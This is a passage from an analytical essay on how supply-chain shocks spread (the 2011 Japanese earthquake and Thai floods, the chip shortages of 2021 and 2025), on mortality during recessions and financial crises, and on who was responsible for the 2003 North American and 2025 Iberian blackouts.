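The earthquake of 11 March 2011 is useful for measuring how stoppages spread because it hit a small part of the economy very hard. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth slowed by 2.2 percentage points, which alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

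Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) investigated how much of the damage spread through supply chains. They used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom among about 750,000 Japanese firms, about 21,000 of them in the disaster area. They compared the sales of firms one to four supply-chain links away from the disaster area with those of firms at least five links away, leaving out every firm based in the four prefectures so that damaged local roads and railways would not distort the comparison.

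| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Change in sales growth, customers' side | Change in sales growth, suppliers' side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
| 2 | −2.8 points | −2.1 points |
| 4 | −2.1 points | −1.0 points |

The effect weakened with distance, as disturbances on a power grid do, but was still measurable four links away in the supply chain. Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, so their direct customers seem to have suffered about as much as they did. The 3.3-point estimate is probably too low because the data include only firms that reported sales in all three years, and so miss any that the tsunami put out of business.

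Two checks by Carvalho and colleagues support the conclusion that the damage spread through the supply chain. First, they found a similar pattern in western Japan, which runs on a different frequency from the east and kept its normal electricity supply, so power shortages are unlikely to explain the harm to firms far from the coast. Second, when they replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared.

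By one estimate, based on a model of the whole economy, the 2011 disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss in the model would have been 0.21 points, so more than half of it depended on those links.

The damage also reached the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, matched American customs and census records with data on who owned each company. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22% of input costs at the American branches of Japanese companies, but only 1% at other firms. Monthly output figures did not exist for each company, so they used its exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. These fell by about the same percentage as the branches' imports of parts, which is what would happen if production required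 inputs in fixed proportions.

Exports might have been a misleading stand-in for production if companies had cut them first to protect their American customers. For carmakers, however, direct production figures were available, and they fell by 59% at the lowest point, similar to the 53% drop in exports for all the Japanese branches.

Boehm and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution at these branches was only 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and workers and machines. Other firms that imported from Japan could switch between materials more easily, with elasticities of about 0.4 to 0.6. One likely reason is that the branches mostly bought specialised parts from their parent companies.

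Even so, total American manufacturing output fell by only about 1%, and the Japanese carmakers' American plants were close to normal by September.

### The Thai floods

Later in 2011, floodwater covered seven industrial parks in Thailand that housed 804 companies. Draining the parks took 33 to 62 days. Thailand had been making about 43% of the world's hard disks, according to *Flood Risks and Impacts* (Haraguchi and Lall, 2013). Worldwide shipments fell from 175.2 million in the third quarter to 123.3 million in the fourth. That drop of 52 million drives was about 7% of a year's shipments at the third-quarter rate.

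Some buyers faced much steeper price rises than others. Citing market research by IHS iSuppli, Eddy (2012) reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* that manufacturers' average price rose from $51 to $66. But Haraguchi and Lall give increases of 80% to 190% for desktop drives. Resellers' markups may explain part of the gap. An executive at the equipment maker Netgear told TWICE that some brokers were adding about another 30% to the manufacturers' 30% increase.

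Western Digital, which made a third of the world's hard drives, partly restarted its flooded factory after 46 days, and Toshiba restarted its own after 114. In June 2012, IHS iSuppli expected production to recover fully by the third quarter but prices to stay above their pre-flood level until 2014. The Bangkok Post's *Mitigating supply chain disruption risks from natural disasters* also reports that the return to pre-flood levels took almost two years.

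Hard drive prices stayed high partly because nervous computer makers had signed long-term contracts at about 20% above pre-flood prices. Two mergers, announced before the floods, also raised the two largest drive manufacturers' share of the market from 62% to 85%, so the floods were not the only cause of the higher prices.

Carmakers' losses depended more on their suppliers than on whether their own factories flooded.

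| | Honda | Toyota | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded assembly plant in Thailand | yes | no | no |
| Days until its Thai assembly plants partly restarted | 174 at the flooded plant | 42 | 29 |
| Cars not built worldwide | 150,000 | 240,000 | 33,000 |

Japan's economy ministry traced most of the industry's losses to one flooded maker of electronic components. Haraguchi and Lall think this was very likely the chipmaker ROHM, and they attribute Nissan's quick recovery to larger stocks and more varied suppliers.

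The World Bank (2011) put Thailand's damage and losses from the floods at 1.425 trillion baht ($45.7 billion), or about an eighth of the country's annual output. This total includes wrecked buildings and machines, so it can't be compared directly with the output losses from banking crises. The Bank estimated that the floods would cut Thailand's 2011 growth from 4.1% to 2.9%. Actual growth was below 1%, but the Japanese earthquake had also hurt Thai factories that year.

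Haraguchi and Lall also quote a United Nations estimate that the floods reduced the world's industrial production by 2.5%. That figure can't be right for a whole year, because Thailand accounts for only about 1% of world manufacturing. It might describe a very short period.

### How small changes in demand become large ones

Companies' reactions can cause large swings in orders even when no factory has closed. This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further they are from the final customer.

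Suppose a carmaker uses 100 chips a week and buys them from a distributor, which buys them from a chip factory. The carmaker and the distributor each keep two weeks' supply in stock, based on their latest week of use or sales. Then the carmaker's needs rise permanently by 10%.

| Week | Chips the carmaker uses | Carmaker's order | Distributor's order to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
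| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 1 the carmaker orders 110 chips to replace those it used and 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The distributor sees sales of 130, so it orders 130 plus 60 more to raise its own stock from 200 to 260. Orders to the factory almost double, from 100 to 190, and then fall well below 100. By the same arithmetic, a 10% drop in the carmaker's needs would cut orders to the factory from 100 to 10 in the first week.

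Shortages distort orders further. Suppose ten carmakers need 10 chips each, but the factory can make only 80 and shares them out in proportion to orders, so each carmaker gets 8. If each then orders 12.5 in the hope of receiving 10, total orders rise to 125 and everyone still gets 8. The factory can no longer tell from its orders how many chips its customers need.

### The chip shortage of 2021

When the pandemic shut car plants and showrooms in early 2020, carmakers cancelled orders for chips. Chipmakers used the freed capacity to make chips for computers and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers had expected, but by then other customers' orders were ahead of theirs.

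Chipmakers could not easily produce more. Their factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, and new factories take years to build. The analysis firm IHS Markit noted that even chipmaking machines were scarce, because they contain chips.

Fires, winter storms and pandemic closures then reduced supply further. A lockdown in June 2021 disrupted plants in Malaysia, the source of 13% of the world's car chips, according to *Chip supply, testing woes to further curb light vehicle production in 2021*. The wait for a chip order grew from three or four months to a year or longer.

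The shortage therefore had causes outside the chip market, but buyers' reactions seem to have made it worse. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Bottlenecks*, Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul conclude that supply bottlenecks in general began with the pandemic and strong demand, and that companies made them worse by trying to build up stocks. Conversable Economist's *The bottleneck story* (2021) compares this stockpiling with the rush for toilet paper in 2020.

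It is hard to say how much of the chip shortage came from panic ordering. In the Commerce Department's survey, demand for the chips that buyers singled out was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, but some of that increase may have been precautionary. However, buyers' typical stocks of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5, so any attempts to hoard them were failing. This suggests that a real lack of capacity was at least a large part of the problem.

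The losses kept exceeding forecasts. In May 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners predicted that carmakers would build 3.9 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $110 billion in revenue. In September, its *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) raised the vehicle forecast to 7.7 million. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that the industry lost over 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The total of 13 million is about 15% of the world's output in 2019. These estimates compare carmakers' announced cuts with their production plans, so they are too high if the plans were unrealistic.

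By mid-2023, about two and a half years after the shortage began, chips no longer limited overall car production. But S&P Global Mobility did not expect production to pass the 2018 level of 94 million vehicles until 2028. Before the pandemic, it had forecast 100 million vehicles a year as soon as 2022, but it later pushed that date past 2030. It attributed only part of this delay to the chip shortage.

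### Nexperia and the memory-chip shortage

S&P Global Mobility warned in 2023 that chipmakers were investing mainly in advanced chips and much less in the older types that cars still need. In late 2025 a political dispute cut off supplies of some of those older chips. The Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, out of concern that its technology might leave Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips.

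Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but carmakes use them in large numbers and have to test any replacement before fitting it. Within weeks, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November, China began allowing some exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order. The two governments had caused the stoppage deliberately and could relax it much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

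The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026 began when companies building data centres for AI bought so much memory that manufacturers shifted production towards them, leaving less for ordinary computers and phones. Prices of some common memory chips more than doubled within a few months. No disaster had closed the factories, so this shortage is a better example than the 2011 shortages of how a supply chain can break down through its participants' own decisions.

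### Why the losses stayed small

Relative to a year's output, the disruptions of 2011 and 2021 cost far less than a typical banking crisis.

| | Output loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese earthquake | 0.47% of Japan's GDP | about 6 months for Japanese car plants in North America |
| Thai floods | 1.2% of Thailand's GDP by an early estimate, probably more | about 9 months for hard-disk production (forecast), almost 2 years for prices |
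| Chip shortage | about 0.2% of world GDP in 2021, using carmakers' lost revenue | about 2.5 years |

The median banking crisis in a rich country costs nearly 70 times as much as Japan lost. The estimate for the chip shortage is rough. It would be closer to 0.3% with S&P Global Mobility's higher count of missing vehicles, and it leaves out other industries and the harm to people who paid more for a car. American used-car prices rose by more than a third in 2021.

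Substitution did much to limit the losses. Buyers could switch manufacturers because hard drives are largely interchangeable, as Western Digital told its investors in 2012. Western Digital's shipments halved in the quarter of the floods, but those of Seagate, whose factories did not flood, fell by only 8%. Toshiba moved some production to the Philippines. Carmakers found it harder to move production to other countries, but a competitor of the flooded component maker made replacement chips.

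Companies also saved scarce parts for their most valuable products. Hard-disk makers gave priority to drives for business servers, which were 7–8% of output but earned higher margins, according to IDC research published by PresseBox. Carmakers put their chips into expensive models, and some made larger profits while selling fewer cars. The units that companies did not make were therefore worth less than the average unit. But the most profitable products are not always the most important, and medical devices were among the products that needed the scarcest chips in 2021.

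Stocks of parts helped until they ran out. A factory with 40 days' supply can work through a three-week closure at its supplier, but one with 5 days' supply is idle for 16 of the 21 days. Substitution seems to get easier with time. Boehm and colleagues found almost none within six months, whereas Carvalho and colleagues, using annual data, found that firms could partly replace one supplier's goods with another's. The two studies cover different firms, so time may not explain all of the difference.

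These limits work best when other producers are unharmed. In 2021 nearly all chip suppliers were short at once, which helps explain why that shortage lasted years rather than months. BIS (2022) found that bottlenecks were still large by historical standards in September 2022, and cited the concentrated chip industry as a prime example of why they persisted.

The location of a disaster matters too. Carvalho and colleagues applied their model to an earthquake that experts expect in Tokai, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. They estimated a more than 50% chance over 30 years of an earthquake that lowers national growth by about as much as the 2011 disaster did. They also estimated a more than 10% chance of one where the loss could reach 2.17 percentage points, over four times the 2011 figure.

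## Deaths and illness in recessions and financial crises

In rich countries, death rates often fall during a recession, even though suicides tend to rise. In poor countries, more infants die when incomes fall. Russia had millions of extra deaths in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Lost output is therefore a poor guide to how many people an economic crisis kills.

### Why fewer people may die

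In the best-known early study, *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, Ruhm (2000) compared American states over time. Total deaths, and deaths from eight of the ten causes he examined, rose when the economy grew and fell when it shrank. Suicide was the main exception. People also smoked more and gained weight in good times, which suggested that recessions save lives by improving habits.

The pattern weakened in later decades, so it was unclear how the 2008 crisis would affect deaths. For *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 300 experts. Half predicted that the recession had raised American mortality, and only 27% that it had lowered it. The paper divides the country into 741 local labour markets and compares those where unemployment rose a lot between 2007 and 2009 with those where it rose less. Each extra percentage point of unemployment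 lowered the death rate by 0.5%. The average rise was 4.6 points, which implies 2.3% fewer deaths a year. The effect seems to have lasted at least ten years, although the estimates after 2009 are imprecise.

Healthier habits can't explain much of the drop in deaths. Quitting smoking, for example, takes years to have its full effect on mortality, but deaths fell immediately. About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession averted were 65 or older, and few of them had jobs to lose.

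Cleaner air is a better explanation, because factories, power stations and traffic all pollute less in a slump. Finkelstein and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much of the drop in mortality it explains. They got 17–35% by combining the local fall in fine particles with earlier estimates of how particles affect the elderly, and about 20% by adjusting for each county's change in air quality. When they used only the changes in pollution that came from slumps in upwind counties, they found that cleaner air might explain the whole drop. Each method needs strong assumptions, so the true share is very uncertain.

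The result is compatible with evidence that losing a job raises a person's risk of death. Suppose a city normally has 1,000 deaths a year, and a recession puts 2,000 people out of work whose normal risk of dying that year is 3 in 1,000. If unemployment raises their risk by half, 3 more of them die. If cleaner air and lighter traffic prevent 26 deaths among everyone else, total deaths fall by 23, or 2.3%.

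About 2.4 million Americans died each year before the recession, so a 2.3% reduction would mean about 55,000 fewer deaths a year. But comparing places can't reveal effects that were the same across the whole country, such as those of stress from the stock market crash. National mortality fell more slowly after the recession than before it, and the recession may or may not have contributed to this. Ruhm later found that in severe national recessions, the reduction in deaths was about twice what unemployment alone would predict. This is some evidence that the nationwide effects were not harmful overall, though the United States has had few severe recessions to study.

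### Suicide and depression

Europe's suicide rate had been falling before the 2008 crisis but rose by 6.5% by 2009. *Austerity and health* estimates that there were 7,950 excess suicides there between 2007 and 2010. Similar calculations give about 4,750 in the United States over the same years and 240 in Canada by 2009. These estimates attribute the whole difference from earlier rates or trends to the recession, so they are wrong if the trend was already changing.

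That seems to have happened in some places. *Suicide and the 2008 economic recession* reports that in England and Wales the increase occurred mostly among men aged 35–44, and that the earlier decline among men aged 16–24 had probably stopped before 2008. *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* found little evidence that the recession had raised American suicides, after allowing for existing trends and seasonal patterns. Finkelstein and colleagues even found that suicides fell more in harder-hit areas, by 1.7% for each percentage point of unemployment between 2010 and 2016. Cleaner air might be part of the reason, since pollution seems to worsen mental health.

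The evidence linking economic crises to suicide is stronger outside the United States. *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* cites a finding that the suicide rate among Irish men was 57% above its earlier trend by the end of 2012, while the rate among women had hardly changed. It also reports increases in suicide of 39% in Japan, 44% in Hong Kong and 45% in South Korea during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Taiwan and Singapore, which had milder slumps, showed no such link. *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and previous pandemics, epidemics and economic crises* reviews 37 studies of suicide after 2008. Of these, 19 found an increase in the population as a whole, and several others found one in particular groups, most often men. The 2008 crisis probably caused thousands of suicides in Europe, but the American total is doubtful.

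Total deaths also leave out a lot of illness. *Austerity and health* reports that the share of people in Greece with major depression in a given month rose from 3.3% in 2008 to 12.3% in 2013. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that an average of four self-reported health measures, one of them poor mental health, improved slightly in harder-hit American states. These findings don't conflict, because none of the four measures improved clearly on its own and Greece had a far deeper slump.

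### Cancer deaths and lost health care

By far the largest estimate of deaths from the 2008 crisis in rich countries is for cancer. Maruthappu, Watkins and colleagues (2016), in *Economic downturns, universal health coverage, and cancer mortality*, compared changes in unemployment and cancer deaths within 75 countries between 1990 and 2009. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.37 more cancer deaths per 100,000 people. They also used 2000–2007 trends to project cancer deaths in 35 countries, and found about 250,000 more deaths than projected between 2008 and 2010.

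Maruthappu and colleagues think that people who lost their jobs also lost access to health care, so doctors diagnosed their cancers later or treated them less well. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Deaths from breast, prostate and bowel cancer, which are often treatable, were higher than expected, but deaths from lung and pancreatic cancer were not. In 2010, about 21,000 of the 23,000 excess deaths from treatable cancers were in nine countries without universal health coverage.

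However, these treatable cancers account for only about 40,000 of the 250,000 deaths. The total is also hard to reconcile with the estimated effect of unemployment, which is 0.37 extra deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point. If unemployment had risen by 3 points in all 75 countries, with their 2.1 billion people, that effect would mean about 23,000 extra deaths a year. The trend method gives 109,000 for 2010 alone, in only 35 countries. Something other than unemployment probably explains most of the difference. For example, progress against cancer may have slowed for medical reasons.

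The United States had no universal health coverage, so an effect of the crisis on cancer deaths should be easy to find there. Finkelstein and colleagues precisely estimated that effect at almost exactly zero. They could have missed harm that was equally severe everywhere, but more people should have lost job-based insurance in places that lost more jobs. The crisis may well have caused some cancer deaths, but an estimate of 250,000 is probably much too high.

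### The 1930s

Large recessions might be deadlier than small ones. Finkelstein and colleagues cite work by David Cutler, Wei Huang and Adriana Lleras-Muney, which found that mortality tends to fall in small recessions and rise in large ones, based on almost three dozen countries over 200 years.

The Great Depression in the United States does not fit this pattern. American life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933 (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009, *Life and death during the Great Depression*). Non-white men gained about eight years. Suicides rose by 22.8% between 1928 and 1932, but they made up less than 2% of all deaths.

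Tapia Granados and Diez Roux also estimated how life expectancy changed with economic growth between 1920 and 1940. In their model, life expectancy rises by 0.88 years in a year with no growth, and each percentage point of growth reduces that gain by 0.20 years. The four yearly falls in output from 1930 to 1933 add up to about 31 percentage points, so the model predicts a gain of 4 × 0.88 + 31 × 0.20 = 9.7 years. The actual gain was 6.2 years, so the model overstates the benefit of a very deep slump, even though it uses data from the Depression. It is based on only 21 yearly observations. Life expectancy had also dipped in 1928 and 1929, so part of the later gain was a return to normal.

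The fall in deaths may also have had little to do with the Depression. LSHTM's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* describes a study of 114 cities between 1929 and 1937 that measured the crisis mainly by the share of banks in each state that suspended business. Much of the fall in deaths came from pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis, which poverty should make worse if it has any effect. More bank suspensions were associated with more suicides and fewer road deaths, but had no clear link with 30 other causes of death. Road deaths were more common than suicides, so the net effect was slightly fewer deaths.

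This comparison is more convincing than the national one because it has far more data and adjusts for each state's own trend. It suggests that the Depression did not greatly change the number of deaths in the United States in the short run. The researchers suspect that deaths would have been higher without relief spending and Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. Alcohol-related deaths rose after the ban ended in 1933.

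### Infant deaths in poor countries

When a poor family's income falls, it may have to cut back on food or medical care. In *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (2011), Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady studied how falls in national income affect infant deaths, using surveys of women in 59 developing countries that covered 1.7 million births. When a country's income per head fell 1% below its trend, infant deaths rose by roughly 0.24 to 0.40 per 1,000 births, with a larger rise among girls than boys. At that rate, a 10% fall in a country with a million births a year would mean 2,400 to 4,000 more infant deaths.

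Friedman and Schady applied the same approach to sub-Saharan Africa and estimated that the 2008 crisis caused 28,000 to 50,000 infant deaths there in 2009. This is several times the estimated number of excess suicides in Europe, and the region had little to do with the American mortgages behind the crisis.

The main weakness is that wars, droughts and epidemics can both lower income and kill infants, so some of these deaths may have had causes other than lost income. The African total is also a projection from past slumps, not a count of deaths in 2009. Still, a link between income and infant deaths is plausible, and richer countries seem to have had one in the past. Ensor, Cooper and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of economic recession on maternal and infant mortality*, found that in 14 high- and middle-income countries, infants and mothers died more often in downturns between 1936 and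 1965, but not in later decades.

### Russia after 1991

Russia had the worst peacetime rise in mortality of any industrial country in modern times. Output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998. From 1990 to 1994, life expectancy fell from 63.8 to 57.7 years for men and from 74.4 to 71.2 for women, according to a 1998 study by Francis Notzon and colleagues. Most of the loss came from deaths between the ages of 25 and 64, and the main causes were heart disease, strokes and injuries. Men did not regain their 1990 life expectancy until about 2011.

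Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in 2003 that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 death rates. This estimate depends heavily on the baseline. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol, and male life expectancy rose from about 62 years in 1984 to 65 in 1987. By 1994 it was about seven years lower than in 1987, but about four years lower than in 1984.

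Alcohol clearly contributed to the deaths. David Zaridze and colleagues (2009) asked the families of nearly 49,000 people who had died in three Siberian cities about their relatives' drinking. They attributed 52% of deaths between the ages of 15 and 54 to alcohol. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) compared Russian regions and concluded that the end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign explains a large share of the deaths, partly because heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive died a few years later. If so, many of these deaths would have happened even without an economic collapse.

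But the campaign can't be the whole explanation. Male life expectancy partly recovered after 1994, then fell again after the financial crisis of 1998, a decade after the campaign ended. People may also drink more because they have lost their work and prospects. Elizabeth Brainerd and David Cutler (2005) thought alcohol and stress about the future were the most important causes, and found less evidence that poor diet or worse medical care was to blame.

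The role of privatisation is more disputed. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) compared post-communist countries and found that mass privatisation programmes were associated with a 12.8% rise in deaths among working-age men. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that this result disappeared after modest changes to the method. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) compared Russian towns that depended on a single industry and found that mortality among working-age men was about 13% higher where privatisation had been fast. This evidence is better because comparing towns within Russia removes the differences between countries. But the towns that privatised quickly may have differed in other ways, and the estimated effect is too small to explain most of the national rise in mortality.

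Failing institutions probably added to the toll. The murder rate more than doubled between 1990 and 1994, and diphtheria, which vaccination had nearly eliminated, killed about 5,000 people across the former Soviet Union. Some employers stopped paying wages for months.

Russia's collapse was only partly an emergent failure. Political leaders dissolved the Soviet Union, freed prices and chose how to privatise. They did not intend the deaths, but they could have chosen differently. Other parts of the collapse were more like a bank run. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in *Disorganization* (1997) that production fell because suppliers were suddenly free to sell to someone else. Each supplier may have acted sensibly, but the supply chain as a whole stopped working. If a factory needs ten suppliers and each has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all ten stay is 35%.

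Russia is relevant to the worst case, although a defender of the bounding argument could exclude it because so much of its collapse was deliberate. Many of the deaths came from lost work, heavy drinking and weak institutions, which an emergent failure could also cause.

### What makes an economic collapse deadly

Relative to population, the estimated death tolls differ by a factor of about a thousand.

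| Deaths | Period | Extra deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths in the US, if Finkelstein and colleagues' local estimate holds nationally | each year from 2007 | about 180 fewer |
| Suicides in Europe, *Austerity and health* | 2007–10 | about 16 |
| Infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, Friedman and Schady | 2009 | about 35–60 |
| Adult deaths in Russia, Men and colleagues | 1992–2001 | about 17,000–20,000 |

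Income explains part of the difference. *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?* notes that downturns in earlier centuries caused severe malnutrition and starvation, and that extra income improves health less as countries get richer. A rich country can lose a tenth of its income and still feed everyone. But Russia was a middle-income country with many doctors and hospital beds, and that was not enough to protect it.

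Welfare spending seems to reduce the harm to health. Finland's banking crisis of the early 1990s cost 70% of a year's output by Laeven and Valencia's measure, and unemployment soared, yet suicides fell. Sweden's experience was similar, and both countries had generous benefits and programmes to help people back to work. *Mortality in working-age population during the Great Recession and austerity in Spain* found that total deaths among working-age people fell faster during the post-2008 crisis than before or after it. Suicides rose sharply only in the second part of the crisis, after the government had introduced austerity measures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the countries differed in many other ways and the recession might have taken time to affect suicides in Spain even without austerity.

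Like Russia, Poland left communism and had a deep recession, but its life expectancy dipped only briefly and was rising again by 1992. Poland's recession was shorter than Russia's, its people drank less liquor, and its government kept paying pensions and unemployment benefits. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered, but a government that can still pay benefits, run hospitals and keep order has several ways to prevent deaths when people lose income.

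Throughout the 2008 crisis, governments in rich countries could still collect taxes and pay staff. The low death tolls in those countries therefore can't bound the harm from a collapse that also stops governments from doing so, even if the initial loss of output is no larger.

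## Whether these crises had a culprit

Official inquiries into the 2003 blackout, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2025 blackout all found serious mistakes, and many of the people and organisations involved blamed one another. These crises can still be emergent failures, because a party can be badly at fault without having intended the crisis or been able to cause it alone.

### Four kinds of responsibility

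Arguments about who caused a crisis often fail to distinguish its trigger, the conditions that let it spread, the party that broke a rule and the party that could have prevented it. In a bank run, the trigger might be a false rumour. The panic spreads because the bank has lent out its deposits in long-term loans. Possibly nobody broke a rule, but a government could have prevented the run by insuring the deposits.

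| | Trigger | What let it spread | Who broke rules | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Power lines touching trees | Overloads that operators did not notice in time | An Ohio utility and two grid coordinators | The same organisations |
| 2008 crisis | Falling house prices | Short-term borrowing and hidden losses | Some lenders and banks | Regulators, though this is disputed |
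| 2011 parts shortage | An earthquake | Shared suppliers and small stocks | Nobody obvious | Manufacturers, in part |
| 2025 blackout | Uncertain | Rising voltage with too little equipment to lower it | Some plant owners; other cases are open | The grid operator, plant owners and rule-makers |

A removal test helps show how much a particular party or fault mattered. The question is whether, without it, another would soon have done the same. If one nervous depositor stays at home, a bank run may not start that morning, but if hundreds of others are equally nervous, it will probably start by the afternoon. Courts usually ask instead whether this particular event would have happened anyway, and that question makes it much easier to find a culprit.

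The result depends on what "soon" means and on what replaces the missing party. The most sensible replacement is a typical organisation, since a perfect one would have prevented almost anything.

### FirstEnergy and the 2003 blackout

The 2003 blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable and listed seven violations of the industry's rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them, and MISO and PJM, which coordinated the grid across several states, committed the other three.

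None of the seven violations concerned trees, although trees had knocked out three of FirstEnergy's main lines. The rules did not specify how far to keep trees from a line, so a list of broken rules can leave out an important cause. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the rules, also had no power to enforce them.

NERC's own final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists nine causes, six of them at FirstEnergy. NERC considered each necessary for the blackout and all nine together sufficient. By this account, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout but did not cause it alone, because the coordinators' failures were also necessary.

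Five of the six causes at FirstEnergy concerned its control room. The alarm software froze at 14:14, and the computer staff noticed only at 14:54, when a second server failed. They restarted the system without checking that the alarms worked or telling the operators. When the first of the three lines failed at 15:05, no alarm appeared. General Electric, which made the software, later traced the fault to a rare timing error.

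NERC argued that organisations are responsible for testing alarms and trimming branches, and refused to blame the software or the trees. The task force also found no evidence of sabotage, according to IT World Canada.

If the alarms had worked, operators would have had about an hour to act before the fast phase of the cascade, which might well have been enough. But FirstEnergy could not show that it had an effective plan for cutting off customers by hand, so its operators might have seen the danger and still failed to stop it. NERC wrote that the absence of any one cause "could have" broken the chain, which is a weaker claim than that each cause was necessary.

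Trimming the trees would have prevented this sequence of failures. The three lines failed for the same reason, and NERC judged that in calm weather the chance of all three failing by coincidence within half an hour was extremely small. But even with the trees trimmed, one power station near Cleveland was already out of service, and if the Perry nuclear plant had also stopped that afternoon, voltage in the Cleveland–Akron area might have collapsed and caused a blackout. The task force counted FirstEnergy's poor understanding of this weakness among the causes of the blackout, but NERC did not, because the blackout did not begin with a voltage collapse.

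Over a longer period, another utility could plausibly have caused a similar blackout if FirstEnergy had not. NERC found the same failings, including power lines touching trees and poorly trained operators, in earlier blackouts such as those of 1965 and 1996. But Congress passed a law in 2005 that led to binding reliability rules, and the eastern grid had no blackout nearly as large in the two decades after 2003. This is some evidence that better practice can make such failures rarer, and that another was not bound to happen soon regardless of what anyone did.

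The penalties were mild compared with the damage. The federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of the grid in Ohio, according to the agency's *Power Blackout*. It was hard to do much more without enforceable rules.

### The dispute over the 2025 blackout

When ENTSO-E published its expert report on the Iberian blackout in March 2026, its president, Damian Cortinas, said, "There is no single cause" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*). The factors ENTSO-E lists include power swings, gaps in voltage control, inconsistent rules and the rapid disconnection of Spanish generators.

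This is good evidence that several things went wrong, but weaker evidence that nobody was mainly responsible. Cortinas also called the report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The experts could not explain many of the early disconnections in Spain, because plant owners said they had no fault records.

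Even so, the experts found that at least ten disconnections had not met the requirements, and that some plants' protection was set to act at too low a voltage (summarised in T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, 2026). Other dangerous behaviour was legal, and the experts explained that voltage control had not been mandatory because excess voltage had never caused a blackout before.

The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power plants. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control the voltage. One became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and the operator did not replace it. Several of the others then absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica replied that it had scheduled enough plants and that they had not controlled the voltage as required.

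The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, the president of their association, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with less synchronous generation than on any other day of the year and had not corrected a known weakness despite repeated warnings. Synchronous generators are the large spinning machines in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which are good at steadying the voltage. The government rejects claims that Spain's reliance on renewable energy was to blame.

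Red Eléctrica and the power companies could both be right to blame each other. Suppose the grid needs plants that can absorb 100 units of reactive power. The operator schedules nine plants that should absorb 12 units each, but they absorb only 10.5, for a total of 94.5, and the grid collapses. The total would have been 105 with a tenth plant, or 108 if the nine had met their obligations, so either side could have prevented the collapse.

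Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has not settled the matter either. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that three cases involve possible "very serious" infringements, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the power company Iberdrola. In June 2026, possible fines totalling €558 million were pending, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). The first fines the CNMC has prepared are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

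The CNMC is not a neutral judge, because it also approves the grid's operating rules. It updated the rules on voltage control only in June 2025, after the blackout. In a separate report, it called the restoration of power "swift and effective" but found that some plants in the restart plan were unavailable when Red Eléctrica needed them (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

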